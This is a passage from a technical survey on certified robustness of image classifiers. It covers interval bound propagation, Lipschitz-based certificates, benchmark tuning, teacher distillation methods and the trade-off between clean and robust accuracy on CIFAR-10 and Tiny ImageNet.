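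Shrinking the box reduces the pressure more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues prove that when more neurons are off than on, the average radius after a ReLU grows faster than the radius before it. With λ = 0.05, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training loss and the ordinary loss rose from 0.56 to 0.81. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.2%, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier IBP result they cite, and certified accuracy was about ten points higher.

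Networks trained with a small λ need a stronger verifier than IBP. As λ fell, the share of images that IBP alone could certify dropped quickly. The share that MN-BaB, a verifier that splits neurons, could certify rose at first because the networks were more accurate, and fell only when λ became very small.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, achieved much the same effect by averaging two losses. Their method MTL-IBP minimizes

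L_MTL = (1 − α) L_attack + α L_IBP,

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α increased. The best balance on CIFAR-10 was at an α between 0.001 and 0.01 for a radius of 2/255, and around 0.5 for 8/255. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the verifier: splitting works less well at large radii, so training has to do more to make the proofs easy.

These methods evidently succeed more because they allow adjusting how strongly the IBP bound affects training than because they estimate the worst-case loss more accurately than IBP does. De Palma and colleagues ran a verifier for 15 seconds on each wrong class to get a close bound on the worst-case loss, and compared it with the training loss. In the networks with the best balance between accuracy and verifiability, the training loss was above this bound at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

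### Tightness before and after training

Mao and colleagues measured how much IBP loses in networks trained by each method. Consider first a network without ReLUs, whose layers have weight matrices W₁ to W_L. For an input box of radius ε in every direction, the tightness of output i is

τᵢ = (|W_L ⋯ W₁| **1**)ᵢ / (|W_L| ⋯ |W₁| **1**)ᵢ,

where |·| removes every minus sign and **1** is a column of ones. The numerator multiplies the matrices before removing the signs, so positive and negative paths can cancel. The denominator removes the signs first, as IBP does, so nothing cancels. For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues apply the formula using only the neurons that are on at a given input. The result is exact for very small boxes. On a small MNIST network trained at a radius of 0.05, its average error was still only 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

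Before training, when the weights are random, IBP is very loose. In a two-layer network with n hidden neurons, n paths connect each input to each output. Their contributions have random signs, so the size of their true sum grows like √n, but IBP adds their absolute values, which grow like n. For independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, the ratio of the expected widths is

τ(n) = √π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π / 2n),

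where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. At a width of 500, this is about 0.056, so IBP's interval is about 18 times too wide. In a wide two-layer ReLU network the ratio is about √2 times larger. It falls exponentially with depth. For L linear layers whose narrowest hidden layer has n neurons, it is at most τ(n) raised to the power L/2, rounded down. With ten layers of width 500, that is less than one in a million. Making the initial weights smaller doesn't help, because it shrinks the numerator and the denominator equally.

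IBP training raises tightness. Mao and colleagues prove that, in linear networks that satisfy certain conditions, a small step reducing the extra loss caused by the box cannot lower tightness. In experiments with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, tightness rose with the IBP training radius and reached 0.98. Training against attacks barely changed tightness.

The table compares five methods on the same four-layer convolutional design. COLT combines attacks with a more precise bounding method instead of IBP. IBP-R trains against attacks and adds a weak IBP-based penalty. Mao and colleagues took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers.

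| Training, CIFAR-10 | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Against attacks | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
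| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. Training against attacks already lowers accuracy to gain robustness, so most of the 18-point drop from 81.2% to 63.0% probably comes from making robustness provable. The drop is unlikely to have made the IBP network more robust, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports that certified training generally produces networks that do worse than attack-trained ones both under attack and on clean data.

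Proofs don't always require high tightness. At 2/255, IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of only 0.033, because a verifier that splits neurons can make up for loose intervals. At 8/255, the two tightest networks did best. The methods differ in more than tightness, so the table alone can't show that tightness caused the loss of accuracy. Mao and colleagues found further evidence that it did in a more controlled experiment, which varied only λ in SABR, at 2/255 on a seven-layer network. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.4 improved both clean and certified accuracy, while tightness fell to about 0.5. At this radius, full IBP training makes a network much tighter than the proofs require.

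### What exact bounds rule out

A tightness of 1 severely limits the weights. In a two-layer linear network, it means that the weight products along the paths from a given input to a given output can't have opposite signs. The overall weight between the two is the sum of those products, so it has the same sign as they do.

Take any two inputs, any two outputs and one hidden neuron. The neuron has weights w₁ and w₂ from the inputs and v₁ and v₂ to the outputs. Four paths run through it, and their products multiply to

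(v₁w₁)(v₁w₂)(v₂w₁)(v₂w₂) = (v₁v₂w₁w₂)²,

which is positive if no weight is zero. The four overall weights have the same signs as the four paths, so they must also multiply to a positive number. Any three of their signs therefore determine the fourth.

With d inputs and d outputs, there are d² overall weights. Under this rule, the signs in one row and one column of the matrix determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 signs are free. That is 19 of 100 when d is 10, and 999 of 250,000 when d is 500. Even a network with the outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ breaks the rule, because three of its overall weights are positive and one is negative.

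Setting some weights to zero can avoid this restriction. If each hidden neuron copies a single input, only one path with a nonzero product connects each input to each output, so no paths can cancel and every combination of signs is possible. Exactness is therefore compatible with any linear function, provided that the hidden layer is wide enough to copy every input, but it rules out most networks whose hidden neurons mix many inputs, as they usually do in trained networks.

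Something similar holds for nonlinear functions. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function, alongside a 2022 result by Mirman and colleagues on the limits of interval certification. The 2020 proof shows that suitable networks exist if they can be as large as needed, but not that a network of ordinary size is enough or that training would find the right weights.

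### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Replacing IBP with a more precise method usually makes the results worse, although it should help if loose bounds lower accuracy. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) showed this by training the same networks with IBP and four other bounding methods. hBox follows linear layers exactly but uses plain intervals for unstable neurons. DeepZ encloses each unstable neuron between two parallel lines. CROWN uses the upper side of the triangle relaxation and chooses between two lower lines. CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bounds.

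The table's precision score summarizes how many images each method could certify, over a range of radii, on one ordinarily trained MNIST network. The last two columns give certified accuracy for convolutional networks trained and certified with the same method.

| Method | Precision score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
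| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP was the least precise method and gave the best results on both datasets across all the networks tested, with one exception. CROWN-IBP (R) was ahead by 0.7 points with a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

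Training with hBox gave worse results than training with IBP, even though hBox is strictly more precise. For any given weights, a strictly more precise method certifies every image that the less precise one certifies, so its best weights are at least as good. Training with hBox must therefore have failed to find the best weights.

Jovanović and colleagues identify two reasons. The first is that the loss can jump when a weight changes slightly. Consider y = h + 1, where h = ReLU(x + w), x lies between −1 and 1, and training can change only w. The input to the neuron then lies between w − 1 and w + 1. CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0 when this interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, and h ≥ x + w otherwise. The resulting lower limit on y is 1 for w between −1 and 0, and w for w between 0 and 1. The limit therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past 0, although the true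 minimum of y stays at 1.

Suppose training needs to reduce this limit and starts at w = 0.5. Gradient descent lowers w, and the limit falls toward 0 but jumps to 1 as soon as w reaches 0. The limit is flat from there down, so the gradient is zero and can't move w back up. In a large network, this limit has many such jumps, while the IBP and DeepZ bounds have none.

The other reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. When Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights along a straight line, IBP's bounds changed in straight segments. The bounds of DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the degree can reach 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the precise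 methods, but removing one flaw often created another, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens the smaller dips. Without smoothing, IBP reached 91.2% certified accuracy and DeepPoly (mathematically identical to CROWN) reached 90.0%. With the faster of two smoothing methods, DeepPoly rose to 91.9% and IBP fell to 90.5%. This reversal is good evidence that optimization causes the paradox, but smoothed DeepPoly beat IBP without smoothing by less than one percentage point.

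Recent methods therefore still rely on IBP, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. But some of the accuracy lost to IBP can be recovered without a larger network. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, a network trained against attacks teaches a certified network of the same design. The certified network learns to keep the values in its last hidden layer close to the teacher's, even under perturbation, while its main loss keeps it verifiable. This significantly improved the balance between clean and certified accuracy, so the earlier networks had not reached the limit of what their design allowed.

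### Certificates from the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz route avoids following a box through the network. It uses a single number K, the most that the output can change per unit change of input. Suppose a network separates two classes by the sign of one score f(x). For any x′ within ε of x,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Kε.

The sign can't change as long as Kε is less than |f(x)|. The network is therefore robust at x to every change smaller than

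|f(x)| / K.

An overestimate of K still gives a valid certificate, but with a smaller radius. For more than two classes, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) requires the highest score to exceed every other score by more than √2·Kε. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. This work usually measures perturbations in the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so its radii aren't comparable with the ℓ∞ radii above.

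This kind of certificate takes one run of the network, with no splitting. But K is a worst case over all inputs, so a single steep region anywhere reduces every certified radius. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because K also becomes ten times larger. The network therefore has to produce large score differences without being steep.

This requirement need not lower accuracy. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that if examples of different classes lie far enough apart, a function can at once be accurate, robust and certifiable from its Lipschitz constant K. But it is hard to find a good bound on K for an actual network.

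The usual bound multiplies the constants of the layers:

K ≤ K₁ × K₂ × ⋯ × K_L.

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's is 1. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a tight bound for the network only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Ten such pairs would give a bound of about a million, making the certified radius about a million times too small.

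Cancellation also loosens the product. In the two-neuron network, the output weights (½, ½) give a product of exactly 1, which is the true constant. The weights (10, −9) produce the same function but give a product of about 19.

### Orthogonal layers and underfitting

Designers can tighten the bound by making the layers orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it preserves the length of every vector. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, and so is the product of the constants for any number of such layers. No layer stretches one direction more than another, so the mismatch between layers disappears.

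Training keeps W orthogonal by adjusting an unrestricted set of numbers and computing W from them, because almost any direct change to W's entries would destroy orthogonality. Two common methods start from a skew-symmetric matrix V, meaning Vᵀ = −V. The Cayley transform computes W = (I + V)⁻¹(I − V), and the matrix exponential computes W = exp(V). Hu and colleagues propose using the Cholesky decomposition to make the rows of a matrix perpendicular to one another, which is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform. GloRo training is a softer alternative that includes the product of the layer constants in the training loss without constraining the weights.

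ReLUs cause a separate problem in these networks. They never lengthen a vector, so the bound stays at 1, but they set negative values to zero, which shrinks the signal. Lipschitz-based networks therefore replace ReLU with MinMax, which sorts each pair of values, smaller first, without losing either. With square orthogonal layers and MinMax, a small enough change to the input almost always produces an output change of exactly the same length, so K = 1 is no longer an overestimate.

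The same property makes the network less flexible. An ordinary classifier can amplify a faint detail that separates two classes and suppress large differences that don't matter, such as lighting, but a square orthogonal layer can do neither. Designers also tend to avoid standard components such as batch normalization, pooling and attention (the central operation in transformers), because they either loosen the network's Lipschitz bound or have no Lipschitz bound of their own.

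As a result, such networks tend to underfit: they perform poorly even on their training data. Hu and colleagues started from LiResNet, then the best design for this kind of certificate. Its developers had found little benefit beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, and at that size the network still could not fit the CIFAR-10 training set, although ordinary networks can fit even random labels. Hu and colleagues suspect that any looseness in the individual layer bounds compounds with depth, so adding blocks restricts the network more than it helps. They improved the results by adding large orthogonal layers near the output and training on better synthetic images. Their network reached 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.1% for LiResNet.

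## How much accuracy do verifiable networks give up today?

The loss of accuracy depends mostly on the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best verifiable networks of one standard design are 8 to 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network of the same design. At 8/255, the gap is 29 to 39 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the gap at 1/255 is 4 to 8 points, but the ordinary network is only 48% accurate there.

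Every network in the table except SortNet, a 2022 design, is a CNN7, which has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The ordinary and attack-trained networks come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), which trained CNN7 for accuracy only, against attacks, and with six certified methods, all in one code library. The IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP networks come from Kaulen and colleagues, who tuned each method more thoroughly. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, learn from attack-trained teacher networks. A dash means the source gives no figure.

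| Setting | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Accuracy only | 91.27% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Against attacks | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, highest clean | 83.10% | – | 60.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, middle of range | 81.96% | – | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.10% | – | 64.61% |
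| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Accuracy only | 91.27% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Against attacks | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP, highest clean | 62.20% | – | 28.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, highest certified | 51.87% | – | 35.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
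| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Accuracy only | 47.96% | – | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Against attacks | 46.79% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.10% | – | 27.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | – | 30.67% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
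| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros for the attack-trained networks are based on ten images each, and the verifier could not prove robustness for any of them within 1,000 seconds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports results for similar networks on 500 images. The verifier certified 1.2% of the images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet. So at a very small radius, some of the robustness from training against attacks can be proved without certified training.

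SortNet is a Lipschitz network, built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. For perturbations of up to 8/255, its certified accuracy is about 4.5 points higher than the best ReLU network's, and its clean accuracy is similar. At 2/255 it does much worse than the ReLU networks, with 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy.

### The cost of robustness and the cost of proof

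The attack-trained network can stand in for the most robust network anyone could train if proofs took no effort. The drop in clean accuracy from a standard network to the attack-trained one is then the loss from robustness, and the further drop to a verifiable network is the loss from provability.

For guarantees, the total loss is the ordinary network's clean accuracy minus the certified network's certified accuracy. The attack-trained network's accuracy under attack splits this loss at the same boundary. The table applies both splits to the ReLU network with the highest certified accuracy in each setting. These are AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 and MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet. All figures are in percentage points.

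| Setting | Clean accuracy lost to robustness | Clean accuracy lost to provability | Guarantees lost to robustness | Guarantees lost to provability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 18.9 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.3 | 25.3 | 48.8 | 6.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 2.5 |

Requiring provability causes most of the loss in clean accuracy, which is the loss that matters to a user whose inputs are nearly always unaltered. For a user who counts only guaranteed answers, most of the loss comes from requiring robustness, because the attack-trained network already fails on many inputs. At 8/255 it fails on more than 57% of the test images, so even a perfect verifier could certify fewer than 43% of them.

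Choosing certified networks with higher clean accuracy reduces the clean accuracy lost to provability to 6.1, 16.8 and 2.9 points in the three settings, but also lowers certified accuracy.

The split of the guarantees is approximate. Attacks miss some counterexamples, so the attack-trained networks' scores overstate their robustness, and the figures in the last column may be too high. They may also be too low, because a different design could be more robust than an attack-trained CNN7.

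Better verifiers could recover only part of the loss from provability. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network withstood attacks on 36.69% of images, and the verifier certified 35.84%. A perfect verifier could therefore recover at most 0.9 of the 6.6 points. At 2/255, it could recover at most 3.3 of the 7.3 points. The rest is robustness that the attack-trained network appears to have and the certified network lacks.

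### Why one result per method is misleading

Every certified method can be tuned to trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so it can produce a range of networks. The ones worth comparing form the Pareto front, where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. Most papers report only one network per method and setting.

Measuring how much certified accuracy rises for each point of clean accuracy lost requires more than one network. Along the SABR front that Kaulen and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean accuracy falls from 83.10% to 81.96% while certified accuracy rises from 60.03% to 64.11%, a gain of about 3.6 points for each point lost. Further along, clean accuracy falls by another 2.1 points, to 79.90%, and certified accuracy rises by only 0.4 points. Someone who saw only the last network would greatly overestimate how much clean accuracy must be lost to certify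 64% of the images.

Comparing methods by single results can also reverse their ranking. In the CTBench results at 2/255, MTL-IBP beat SABR on both measures, with 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy against 77.86% and 63.61%. On the tuned fronts, SABR's middle network beats the MTL-IBP network with the highest clean accuracy (81.54% clean, 62.82% certified). MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy is still slightly above SABR's.

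Researchers have also tuned for different goals. CTBench was tuned for certified accuracy alone, while De Palma and colleagues maximized the sum of clean and certified accuracy. According to Kaulen and colleagues, most papers don't disclose their goal.

To compare whole fronts, Kaulen and colleagues ran the same automated search for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP:

1. Choose a combination of settings, including the learning rate, the training radius, the training schedule and the method's own trade-off parameter. The first ten combinations are random. After that, a statistical model of the results so far picks the combination that it predicts will extend the front most.
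2. Train a CNN7 with these settings. Measure its clean accuracy, and estimate its certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers.
3. Repeat for 100 trials, and run the whole search three times with different random seeds. This gives 300 trials per method on each benchmark.
4. Merge the three fronts and remove near-duplicates. Run α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

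The table compares some of the tuned networks with the earlier published results that Kaulen and colleagues used as baselines. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Setting | Method | Earlier result | Tuned result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
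| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

The older methods had been undertuned. CROWN-IBP gained more than five points on both measures at 2/255. One reason is that later researchers had stopped mixing the ordinary loss into IBP and CROWN-IBP training, and both methods worked better with it in the search.

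The largest gain in the table, for SABR on Tiny ImageNet, overstates the search's benefit. De Palma and colleagues had already reached 38.68% clean and 25.85% certified accuracy with SABR, so the search improved on the best earlier result by two to three points.

Mao and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they implemented the methods in one library, tuned them systematically and corrected errors in how earlier code handled normalization layers. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 0.52 points in the published results to 0.10 points in the new comparison.

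The search may have discarded some networks that α,β-CROWN, the stronger verifier, would have ranked higher, because the fast verifiers can rank networks differently. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the fast verifiers and α,β-CROWN was only 0.33 among the networks on the front, compared with an average of 0.76 across all methods and settings.

### Little progress at larger radii

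On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined Pareto front. The IBP network with the highest certified accuracy has 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy. Its counterpart trained with MTL-IBP, a newer method, has 51.87% and 35.74%, less than one point higher on each measure. IBP training dates from 2018, though this version includes improvements from 2021. When clean accuracy matters more, IBP and CROWN-IBP do best.

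Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, and they find a similar ceiling on MNIST at 0.3. SortNet's 40.39% suggests that the ceiling at 8/255 applies to ReLU networks trained with interval bounds, not to all certified networks. But SortNet's clean accuracy is no better than that of the ReLU networks, so it doesn't reduce the larger loss.

Newer methods have improved accuracy more at small radii than at large ones. At 2/255, SABR's middle network has 10.6 points more clean accuracy and 8.6 points more certified accuracy than the tuned IBP network in the table above.

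### Tuning on the test set

A test set measures generalization only if it is not used to choose the network. Researchers in certified training have commonly broken this rule by using test accuracy to choose training settings. Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main experiments to keep their results comparable, and the CC-Dist results have the same problem.

To check the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search, tuning on a validation set made of a random 20% of the training images and using the test set only for the final evaluation. Every front at 2/255 was worse than the one tuned on the test set, as was nearly every result at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalize. But if the new networks were trained on only the remaining 80% of the training images, the smaller training set could explain part of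 the drop.

Luck also inflates the fronts, because the search trains each combination only once and a favorable random seed can put a network on the front. When the researchers retrained with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most half a point. Smaller differences, including several between the top methods in the first table, mean little.

Testing more carefully takes much longer. At 2/255, verifying the SABR front took 1,585 hours and the MTL-IBP front 1,311 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 227 and 208 hours. Almost the same networks came out best, though with slightly lower certified accuracy.

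### Learning from attack-trained teachers

Attack-trained networks have much of the accuracy that certified networks lack, so two 2026 papers used them as teachers. CC-Dist copies the teacher's last hidden layer and builds on CC-IBP. CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, averages the scores from an attack and from IBP before computing the loss. The next table shows the teacher's effect, averaged over six training runs. ImageNet64 is the shrunken version of ImageNet. The last column gives the share of the clean-accuracy gap between CC-IBP and the teacher that CC-Dist closed.

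| Setting | Teacher, clean | CC-IBP, clean / certified | CC-Dist, clean / certified | Clean gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% | 43% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% | 16% |

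All the gains are statistically significant except the one in certified accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet64, CC-Dist has roughly twice the certified accuracy that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018, and clean accuracy has risen from 15.96% to 28.62%. CC-Dist's clean accuracy is still almost 12 points below its teacher's.

The teacher has to be robust. With an ordinary teacher at 2/255, the student's clean accuracy was almost unchanged, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below what CC-IBP achieves alone. On Tiny ImageNet, a more accurate teacher of another design, with 50.90% clean accuracy, produced a student with lower clean and certified accuracy, perhaps because that teacher had trained for only 30 passes through the data instead of 100.

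AD-CERT copies the teacher's output probabilities instead of its hidden values. For each image x, an attack on the student finds a perturbed image x_adv. The student then minimizes

L = (1 − α) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α L_IBP,

where KL measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. The usual loss on an attacked image can always fall further if the correct class's score pulls further ahead. The KL term is smallest at a finite lead, set by the teacher's probabilities, which may make training smoother.

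*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that its method, AD-CERT, beats CC-Dist by 5.4 points in certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255, with both methods run in the same library and using the same teacher. But CC-Dist ran with AD-CERT's settings, without retuning, and certified only 59.80%, compared with 64.43% in its own paper. AD-CERT's lead over that original result is less than one point.

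The advantage of the teacher-based methods also looks smaller when they are compared with the tuned fronts. On Tiny ImageNet, a SABR network with no teacher has 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, which beats AD-CERT on both measures. CC-Dist still has 1.8 points more clean accuracy than the SABR network in the first table, at about the same certified accuracy. At 8/255, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 1.8 points higher than that of the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy. At 2/255, the differences are around half a point or less. A search as wide as the one by Kaulen and colleagues might reveal larger gains from teachers.

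Much of the gap to the teachers remains. AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 9.5 points below its teacher's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 19.9 points below at 8/255, and 6.7 points below on Tiny ImageNet. The differences in accuracy under attack are smaller, at 4.0, 5.3 and 2.0 points.

CC-Dist comes closer to its teacher at 2/255, withstanding attacks on 70.6% of images compared with the teacher's 73.3%. The verifier certified 64.4%, so a stronger one might certify up to six points more. CC-Dist's clean accuracy is still 6.6 points below its teacher's, a gap that no verifier could close.

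## Would accuracy and robustness conflict even if proofs were free?

Training against attacks lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, especially at larger radii, even though it isn't designed to make networks easier to verify. Better proofs can't recover that loss. On some artificial tasks the loss is unavoidable, because no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. No one has proved this for standard image datasets, where a shortage of training data may explain much of the loss. Separately, ordinary training can produce a fragile network even when an equally accurate robust one exists.

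### A task where accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is an independent, normally distributed number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

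Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a change of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1.

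Other classifiers have the same weakness. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite class. An attacked input whose strong feature indicates the correct class therefore looks like an unaltered input of the opposite class whose strong feature indicates the wrong class. Any classifier that labels the first input correctly will mislabel the second.

Let e₁ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then

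clean error: δ = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂

accuracy under this attack: (1 − p)·e₁ + p·e₂.

Since p is at least ½, the second quantity is at most p/(1 − p) times the first. A classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ therefore has robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, this gives the following limits:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
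| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the limit in the first row.

This limit applies to networks of any size, because the argument uses only the classifier's answers and so holds for every possible function from inputs to classes. Unlimited training data and a perfect verifier wouldn't remove it. High robust accuracy on this task requires giving up almost five percentage points of clean accuracy.

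Tsipras and colleagues also found that clean accuracy on real images fell further as the training radius grew. On MNIST, training against changes of up to 0.1 left clean accuracy at about 99.3%, while a radius of 0.3 lowered it to 97.4%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.6% at a radius of 2/255 and to 79.6% at 8/255. We would expect these drops if the images contain weak features like those in the artificial task, but they could also have other causes.

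### Are real classes far enough apart?

The limit arises because the classes overlap, so two nearly identical inputs can have different labels. Mangal and colleagues object that it is unreasonable to ask for robustness in this setting, because an adversarial example should cause an error, not a switch between two equally valid labels.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real classes overlap by computing the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The minimum distances for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (animal photographs in nine groups) leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images.

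| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training images | Twice the usual radius (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

Every distance is greater than 2ε, so the regions of allowed changes around images of different classes never meet.

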